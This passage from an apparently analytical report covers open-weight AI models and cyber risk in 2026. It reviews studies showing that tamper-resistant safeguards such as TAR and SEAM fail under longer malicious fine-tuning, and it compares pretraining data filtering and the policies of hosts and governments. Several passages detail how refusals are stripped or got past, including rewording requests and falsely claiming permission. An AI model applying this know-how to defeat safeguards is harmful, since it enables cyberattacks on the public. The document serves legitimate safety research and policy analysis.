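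British officials' statements that autumn also show how quickly the public record can change. In September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its marked rise and dated the start to September. The statements aren't about quite the same thing, since attacks can increase without keeping pace with the discovery of flaws. Even so, anyone who relied on the public record in early October would have missed a rise that was already under way.

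That rise does not show that Lambert's critics were right about GLM-5.3. It began soon after both the model's release and ARTEX's appearance, and the FBI found mostly DeepSeek models on attackers' systems. The FBI lists GLM among the models that ARTEX can use but names no attack carried out with GLM. The Center for AI Safety concludes from DeepSeek's role that models behind the frontier can already raise the threat significantly. If that is right, the debate has focused too much on the newest and most capable release.

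Defenders may also have prevented some of the harm. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month, according to the NCSC's chief executive. An autumn without attacks could mean either that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic feared or that the warning and the patches worked.

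Lambert has since publicly reconsidered his position. On 25 October, introducing the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), he and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and what would change their minds. Five days later, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a recent run of critical software flaws, which some were calling "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert was still cautious about counting harm, because he thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, and that cryptocurrency thefts were a poor indicator because that industry has always had many.

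### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The strongest evidence for Lambert's critics would be recovered files showing that attackers had used GLM-5.3 or a later open model in serious intrusions they couldn't have managed before. An increase in attacks that depend on the abilities these models showed in tests would also support their case. A link to the models would be hard to dismiss if criminals regularly turned published security fixes into attacks, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox tests, before users received the update, and did so more often after each strong open release. More warnings about AI-assisted attacks in general will do little to settle the question because they don't separate the model's role from that of the framework around it.

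Lambert's side would have a stronger case if a year or more passed without such cases while investigators kept recovering attackers' systems. The case would be stronger still if those systems mainly used closed models and cheap older ones, and if losses from attacks stayed level as open models improved. The comparison would have to allow for better defences, perhaps by looking at organisations that are slow to install patches, since they would be the first to suffer if attackers became more capable.

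Investigators would need to count cases to learn how often attackers use modified models. Suppose they recovered 30 attackers' systems and found no fine-tuned model on any of them. If those systems were a random sample, the true share of attackers who use one would probably be below 10%. But recovered systems tend to belong to careless people, and someone able to fine-tune a large model may also be better at hiding it. Investigators could reduce this bias by including systems that police seized, since their owners had not left them open by mistake. They could also record whether the weights of each model they found matched the developer's release.

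## Tests of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have proposed many ways to build safeguards into a model's weights so that further training does not remove them. In most tests, these safeguards slowed attackers who had the weights but did not stop them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better in experiments on biology, but nobody has shown that it works as well for hacking or propaganda.

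### One move against many

The developer of an open model has to finish protecting it before release. An attacker then chooses the training data, the method and the number of steps (updates to the weights). As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues point out in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the developer can't respond to a longer attack with longer defensive training.

The attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. The defence also has to leave ordinary users with a good model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong protection but leave a useless model. A fair test therefore measures the model's ability as well as its harmfulness, before and after the attack.

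No safeguard can stop an attacker who has enough computing power to train a new model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with a limited budget, for example one who stops after 500 fine-tuning steps. Real attackers have little reason to stop there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more.

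Slowing most attackers also achieves little, because one who succeeds can share the modified model. 10a Labs found more than 1,000 accounts making uncensored models, and a defence that stopped 99% of them would still leave about ten.

### Rehearsed attacks and traps

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which is meant to make training on harmful examples ineffective. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is meant to ruin its general ability in the process.

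Both strategies work on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a set of answers. Fine-tuning on harmful answers lowers the loss on those answers. Anchoring should keep that loss high, while self-destruction should make the loss on ordinary tasks rise as the loss on harmful answers falls.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is an anchoring defence that rehearses attacks before release. Tamirisa and colleagues start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, they simulate a short fine-tuning attack on it and measure how safe the attacked model still is. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Over many rounds, they look for weights θ that minimise

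λ₁ · (average of R(A(θ)) over simulated attacks A) + λ₂ · K(θ)

A(θ) is the model after attack A. R is low if the attacked model is still safe, and K is low if the model, before any attack, still has its general abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

The choice of R turned out to matter a great deal. Earlier researchers had rewarded a high loss on harmful answers after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss shot up during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attack then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge they instead rewarded high entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

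H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

If the model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H is about 0.33, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two are equally likely. Rewarding this uncertainty eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in the rehearsals, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

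SEAM, a self-destruction defence that Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang presented in 2026, sets a trap. It depends on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful answers, g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks and φ the angle between them. A small training step of size η towards harmful answers then changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

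−η · |g_h| · |g_b| · cos φ

If the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in similar directions, the cosine of the angle between them, cos φ, is positive, and training on harmful answers also makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients point in opposing directions and cos φ becomes negative. With a step size of 0.1, gradients of length 1 and cos φ = −0.5, each step of training on harmful answers then raises the loss on ordinary tasks by 0.05. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and directly raises its loss on harmful answers.

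These formulas also show where the protection may fail. SEAM's formula describes a small step away from the released weights, and nothing keeps the two gradients opposed once the attacker has moved the weights. TAR's rehearsed attacks are short, and a real attack can be longer. Zloczower and colleagues find a similar limit in all fifteen defences, because each one protects against a finite model of the attacker and nobody can hold attackers to that model after release.

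Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that two defences, TAR and SEAM, fail even without retraining.

### Early claims did not survive retesting

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's internal representation of harmful answers towards random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, modest changes to the attack overturned the conclusions of the original tests. In some cases the only change needed was a different random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the order of the training examples. If a defence depends on such details, surviving one training run is weak evidence that it will survive another.

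Other researchers have had similar results. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result in tests by outsiders is several hundred fine-tuning steps. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because one step usually uses several examples. At ten per step, 10,000 examples make only 1,000 steps. Casper and colleagues also report that when a defence lasted longer, the model usually lost much of its general knowledge and fluency.

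Designers have trouble testing their own defence because they usually know which attacks it can withstand, and they stop improving it when it passes their tests. An attacker starts from the finished defence and looks for an attack those tests left out.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues changed the attack simply by running it for longer. They applied six of the fifteen defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). This gave 72 defended runs. They also attacked an undefended copy of each model in the same way.

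The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and ability with 600 questions from four standard tests, 21 times during each run. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.37.

The result was clearest for Llama 3.1, where the defences made almost no difference by the end of the full attack. At the highest learning rate, its six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. The defences usually didn't delay the rise in harmfulness much either. In most defended runs, it rose during the first third of the training, as it did in the undefended models.

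The count of 72 out of 72 makes the results sound worse than they are, because it includes every increase in harmfulness, the smallest of which was 0.022. In some runs harmfulness stayed low, and in others the model lost much of its ability. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence | Model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
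| Vaccine | Llama 2 | 0.39 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP | Zephyr | 0.52 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA | Qwen3 | 0.24 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA | Zephyr | 0.07 or less | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Vaccine trains a model to refuse while disturbing its internal representations. It failed completely here, since the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make a model destroy its own abilities when it is attacked, but the attacked model kept most of them, so the defence hardly worked.

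VAA, which trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, did better. Qwen3's ability fell to roughly the level of guessing on questions that mostly have four options. Although VAA is an anchoring defence, this run came closest to what self-destruction is meant to achieve.

VAA's result on Zephyr is the strongest in the study, because harmfulness stayed at or below 0.07 at every learning rate. But even before any attack, the defence lowered Zephyr's score on the ability tests from 66.4% to 42.5%. If guessing scores about 25%, the defence removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Few developers would release a model weakened this much, and some of its apparent safety may come from being too weak to write a useful answer to anything.

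The study did not include TAR or SEAM, so its results apply to them only by analogy. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one set of harmful examples, and varied only the learning rate and the length of training. A real attacker could adapt the attack to the defence, so the defences would probably do worse in practice than they did in the study. The one defence that held might also have failed in a longer run.

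### Defences in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences using TamperBench's search for the most damaging set-up. They applied each defence to three models with 8 billion parameters, and no defence withstood the attacks while leaving the model useful.

Four of the seven defences, including the self-destruction method SDD, made almost no difference on two of the models. After malicious fine-tuning, the average harmfulness of the defended versions was within 0.04 of the undefended ones. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

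The seventh safeguard, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Hossain and colleagues also tested a Llama 3 model published by TAR's developers, in case their version was better. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But even before the attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

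These results could reflect poor settings for the defences, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them, Booster and a version of TAR. Tuning hardly helped against a full attack, and harmfulness still reached at least 0.82. It did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Under that attack, the tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one Llama model.

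The weak attack resembles an accident, such as a company fine-tuning a model on customer messages that include a few harmful ones. Defences of this kind may therefore be worth having for honest users, who far outnumber attackers. Similarly, another defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious fine-tuning.

### Keeping the knowledge out

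O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material, whereas all the defences described so far try to make it inaccessible after a model has learned it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Since the models were otherwise alike, any difference between them should come from the missing text.

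An automatic filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. The strictest version removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the models.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice quiz on biology that experts consider related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. Someone could score 46% on the original quiz by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never presented the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall loss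 in general abilities.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the defences applied after pretraining could. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

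This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive substantial fine-tuning. The result makes sense because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the knowledge that an ordinary model already contains, rather than just uncover it.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. The models were pretrained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $150 at the hourly price in Wei and colleagues' hacking study. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, say it isn't clear that any such resistance to fine-tuning would meaningfully hinder an attacker.

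Data may be the stronger barrier. The research collection and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that material is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material might require more money and rarer expertise. However, O'Brien and colleagues say nobody knows how good such a collection would need to be for fine-tuning to work.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on a separate quiz. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for long technical documents that the person would struggle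 to understand.

The researchers thought that also teaching a model false facts about biological threats might protect it better than filtering alone. It did not, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the quiz. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess well.

The experiments used small models with no conversational training, and a quiz can't show whether someone could carry out dangerous work. A larger model might also learn a subject from fewer documents, so a filter would have to catch more of them. OpenAI removed some of the biology data from gpt-oss's training set, with no substantial effect. This suggests that how thoroughly developers filter matters, but they publish too little about their filters to compare them closely.

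### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best-known attempt to do something similar for hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

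The comparison with a similar version is valuable, and few developers publish one. But the reduction was small compared with what the model had gained from its other training. Constantin reported that the previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test. The version without the measures scored 57.5 points higher, and the released version scored 48 points higher, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the hacking material.

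There are two likely explanations. The filter may have missed material that teaches hacking, or general programming practice may have taught the model most of what it needed for the test. In either case, the released model was still very capable and later matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Repeated attempts could also cancel out the difference. If two independent attempts each had an 81% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time, which is more often than a single attempt with the unfiltered version. Real attempts, however, are not fully independent.

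Moonshot's removal may also have come too late to keep the model from learning about computer security. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. If so, the removal probably did not affect K3's pretraining, when the model would have learned most of what it knows about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues got their results by filtering from the start of pretraining.

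No public result shows whether fine-tuning can restore the missing 9.5 points, or how much training that would take. Moonshot could find out by giving both versions the same extra security training in private. The removal would offer little protection after release if the filtered version caught up almost at once, but it would make an attacker's work harder if that version needed far more training to reach the same score.

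The company's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still give many people hacking skills that they could previously get only from a restricted model.

### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering seems to work best when only a small number of documents contain the information to be removed. A particular fact about a virus may appear in a few hundred scientific papers and almost nowhere else. If a developer removes those papers, the model can't work the fact out from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for their biology quiz.

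Hacking depends much more on general skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, notice where the program doesn't behave as its author intended, write more code and correct it when it fails. Programmers do the same things when they fix ordinary bugs. A developer who removed everything that teaches these skills would be left with a model that can't program. Casper and colleagues list this problem as an open question because attack and defence use such closely connected abilities.

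Filtering could still remove some specialist knowledge, such as the details of known exploits or how a particular security product works. But an attacker can often supply these details in the prompt. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had just published. No filter could have removed these fixes from the training data, because they did not exist when Z.ai trained the model.

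The difficulty of getting good data may also protect less against hacking than against biological threats. A model can practise on deliberately flawed software, where exploits can be tested immediately, as Wei and colleagues' small experiment showed. Many answers in biology can't be checked as quickly because they need a laboratory or an expert to confirm them. An attacker who wants to restore a model's hacking skill may therefore need exercises more than rare documents.

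A strict filter would also hurt defenders. A model that had never read about common security flaws would probably be worse at spotting them in its own code, which companies would use. Moonshot decided to keep general programming skill for its users, and much of the hacking ability seems to have come with it.

Propaganda is even harder to filter out of training data, because writing it takes almost no specialist knowledge. A model that can write a newspaper column, an advertisement or a politician's speech can also write a misleading post. The person running the campaign supplies the claim, as the researchers did in InfoOps Bench. Removing all persuasive writing would make the model less useful to teachers, charities and ordinary political campaigns, and the model could still imitate a few examples in a prompt.

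Researchers have tested filtering hateful and otherwise harmful text out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked versions of one of Maini's filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

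Maini, Li and their colleagues suggest that a model may need to have seen harmful behavior to recognize and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests, but not to precise technical facts. Their distinction fits the results so far, though it comes from comparing studies that used different models and filters. A direct test would train models of the same design, some on data without a technical subject and others on data without abusive writing, and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing knowledge or behavior.

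## How developers, hosts and governments have acted on the evidence

No safeguard built into an open model's weights has reliably survived a determined attempt to train it away. A developer's main protection against misuse is therefore deciding whether and when to publish the model. OpenAI and Z.ai have approached that decision differently. Hosting sites and governments have begun to set rules, but most of these don't seem to cover someone who modifies a model at home and shares the result.

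### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond existing models and tools, or by its absolute risk, which is the risk of the model itself measured against a fixed limit.

Judging a release by its marginal risk makes sense up to a point. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, holding back a second one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of it. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model raises the total risk by 5%, the risk after n releases is

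R_n = R_0 × 1.05^n

Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss that small increases in risk can add up across releases. If 15 releases each raise the risk by 5%, it roughly doubles. Hacking ability has grown in a similar way, through several open releases between gpt-oss and the far more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. One of those releases, GLM-5.3, was a larger step that more than doubled its predecessor's score for building exploits.

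The result also depends on which existing tools the developer compares the model with. Axios reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was worse at building exploits than two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it added no new ability compared with them. But a criminal can't download a closed model, and OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. GLM-5.3 was a large step up from what a criminal could already run in private.

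A fixed limit avoids both problems but creates others. Someone has to decide where to set the limit and how to measure models against it, and outsiders have to be able to check the result. OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds even with METR, which was reviewing the method. A fixed limit can also put a careful developer at a disadvantage if it holds back a model while a rival releases one that is just as dangerous.

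Developers could keep the useful part of the marginal standard by comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, instead of with the previous month's releases. Everyone could then see how small steps add up.

OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with o3, which was below OpenAI's High capability level, to test it against a fixed limit. It also compared that version with rival open models to test how much the release would add to what was already available. Neither comparison gave OpenAI a reason to withhold the model, and it published the weights in August 2025.

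### What a two-week delay can do

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to Axios, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, but customers could already use the model through subscriptions and a paid online service, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article published before the weights came out. The delay still mattered because it gave Z.ai time to watch for misuse, close accounts and change its mind. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would lose control over how people modified or used the model.

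A delay also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would fix about 28% in two weeks and 88% in 90 days. A two-week delay would help, but most of the flaws would still be there when the developer released the weights.

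Two weeks was also too short for independent tests to inform the decision. CAISI published its assessment in mid-September, after the release. Whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the safeguards doesn't seem to have worked, since Anthropic later bypassed them with simple techniques.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while still holding back the full model, which has 753 billion. If the smaller model has much of the same hacking skill, the delay gave less protection than it seemed to.

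Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harm to see how dangerous it could become, which is the most useful thing a developer could do with a delay. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The test protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel or postpone the release after a bad result.

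### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves up

Hosting sites decide which modified models strangers can easily find. Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* dates the rules to April 2025 and records no change up to October 2026.

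In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still offered several other models on the site, advertised as unrestricted or stripped of their refusals. One was another modified GLM-5.3, available to users who accepted some conditions. In the maker's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts also still offered models they described as built for attacks. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and left the others.

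The wording of the policy may explain part of this. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that someone designed it for break-ins, so Hugging Face could reasonably leave a general uncensored model alone. But that doesn't apply to models whose makers say they built them for attacks. A rule about design is also easy to evade, because a maker can delete the word "offensive" from the description and upload the same weights.

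Judging models by what they can do would be harder to evade but would apply to far more of them. For example, a ban on models that will build exploits for anyone would also remove Z.ai's original GLM-5.3. Hugging Face does consider possible misuse, but only for child sexual abuse material and pro-terror material. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk that it could generate either. This rule could cover a model fine-tuned to write extremist propaganda, but probably not one fine-tuned for ordinary political deception.

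GitHub, which hosts code, bans material that directly supports an attack or malware campaign already causing harm, but makes an allowance for tools that had a legitimate use before the abuse. This rule helps security researchers, who often need to publish working exploits. It would probably also allow a hacking model that nobody has yet tied to an attack.

Hugging Face also considers options short of deletion when users flag a model as high risk: making the model less prominent, asking its owner to make it private, requiring people to request access, or disabling access. Requiring requests at least gives Hugging Face a record of who asked for the model. None of these measures affects copies held elsewhere.

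10a Labs found that about 338 original uncensored models had recently been appearing each month, few enough for two or three full-time staff to spend an hour on each. Compressed copies would add to the work, but software could match many of them to their originals. Testing what each model can do would cost much more, and Hugging Face would still have to decide what counts as a violation.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

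The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

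Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set out when it expects this to happen:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the person modifying a model can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission sets the threshold for the modification at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification, but someone who modifies a systemic-risk model on this scale takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule it.

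Almost no harmful fine-tuning would come near this threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, so a modification on similar chips would have to take more than about 700,000 hours to cross it. Wei and colleagues improved their hacking agent with no more than eight hours of chip time. At the hourly price they paid, an attacker with $1 million could buy only about 220,000 hours.

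The Commission's test measures how much someone has changed a model. This is a reasonable way to decide who should write the model's documentation, but a poor way to measure danger, because fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals. People who publish uncensored models will therefore seldom count as providers. The original developer of a systemic-risk model must still consider how people might misuse it, including after they modify it.

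### The American order and the bills in Congress

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

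The order does not mention open weights. A closed model can stay restricted long after trusted partners get access, but the important date for an open model is when its weights become public. The order sets no minimum time between partner access and publication. It also rules out using this arrangement to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or distributing a model.

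The order separately directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies whether they use a fine-tuned open model or a closed one, but prosecutors still have to find them.

The administration has since become stricter. In August, according to Axios, it seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as the administration's current approach, and reported that the White House had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

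Three main proposals were before Congress in early December, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government could block a model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
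| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

The power to block a release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because no regulator can recall published weights. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Open models advanced from gpt-oss to Kimi K3.1 Pro in less than 18 months.

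Controls on developers may do little about modified copies of their models. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, his colleague Scott Franklin praised it for covering only companies that invest heavily in AI research and development, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte. Such a limit protects small companies from heavy regulation, but it would also exempt nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals at home.

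The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This fits an agent that breaks into a website by mistake better than an attack that a hacker intended. After such an attack, a court might also have to decide whether the original developer or the person who changed the weights was responsible for the model's behaviour. Lawmakers could settle this by defining who counts as the developer of a modified model.

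National law also has limited reach. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and the United States can't put evaluators inside Z.ai or Moonshot without China's agreement. An American licensing system could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but people in the United States could still download Chinese ones.

### Limits, openness and better security

The main argument for limiting the release of the most capable models' weights is that nobody can undo it, while a developer who waits can still publish later, when the evidence is better or defenders have caught up. On 17 August, soon after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but it had published an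 open model a year earlier.

Limits have less effect if only some developers accept them. A limit on only the most capable weights may also miss the models that attackers prefer, such as the cheap DeepSeek models that dominated the ARTEX campaigns.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them too. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models hindered its work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack a company can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get its account flagged. According to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*, the incident revived the dispute in Washington over restricting open models.

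Delangue's company makes its money from open AI models, but the incident did happen, and it is a good argument for having capable open models. It is a weaker argument for publishing every new one, because GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Closed-model companies could also give trusted defenders versions that refuse less, as long as they arrange this before an emergency. The June executive order takes a step toward this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate.

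The research argument for open models is stronger. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. Researchers also need the weights to properly carry out most experiments on why refusals fail and whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Open models also keep a few companies from controlling who may use AI and for what.

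In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cybersecurity analyst Tom Uren (2026) argues that debates about restricting models miss the point. He thinks governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run something as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and spend more of their effort on securing systems. He was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Less than six months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

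Uren also argues that a model can't distinguish legal security work from crime without information about the user's intentions. His example is the low-skilled attacker in the OALABS case. Claude and GPT-5.2 flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the attacker got past each one by rewording the request and claiming permission. If closed models with company monitoring did no better, refusals in an open model can't provide much protection.

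Governments have started to act on this view. Under the June order, federal agencies were to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, check them and distribute patches in order of priority. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a draft House bill from June would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to models that can find and fix flaws.

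Better security protects against every attacker, whichever model they use. But it takes time, and many organisations are slow to install patches, so even someone who accepts Uren's argument could reasonably want longer delays before models are released. Better security also doesn't address propaganda, which doesn't exploit software flaws. Rules for influence operations would have to deal with fake accounts and paid networks, where the choice of model matters less.

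### What Casper and colleagues recommend

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems and ask developers and researchers to work on them, but do not propose a ban or a legal limit. Many of the problems concern safeguards inside the model, such as filtering training data and making the weights harder to tamper with. They accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble. To learn which filters work, researchers would need developers to publish how much data they removed and how much computing this took.

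They also want developers to test open models after tampering with them. Fine-tuning is the usual method, but an attacker could also delete parts of a model, merge it with another or compress it. These changes can weaken safeguards too, and researchers have not yet tested them properly against defences designed to resist tampering. Without common tests, a developer could add a superficial safeguard that passes the developer's own evaluation but fails when an attacker uses a different method.

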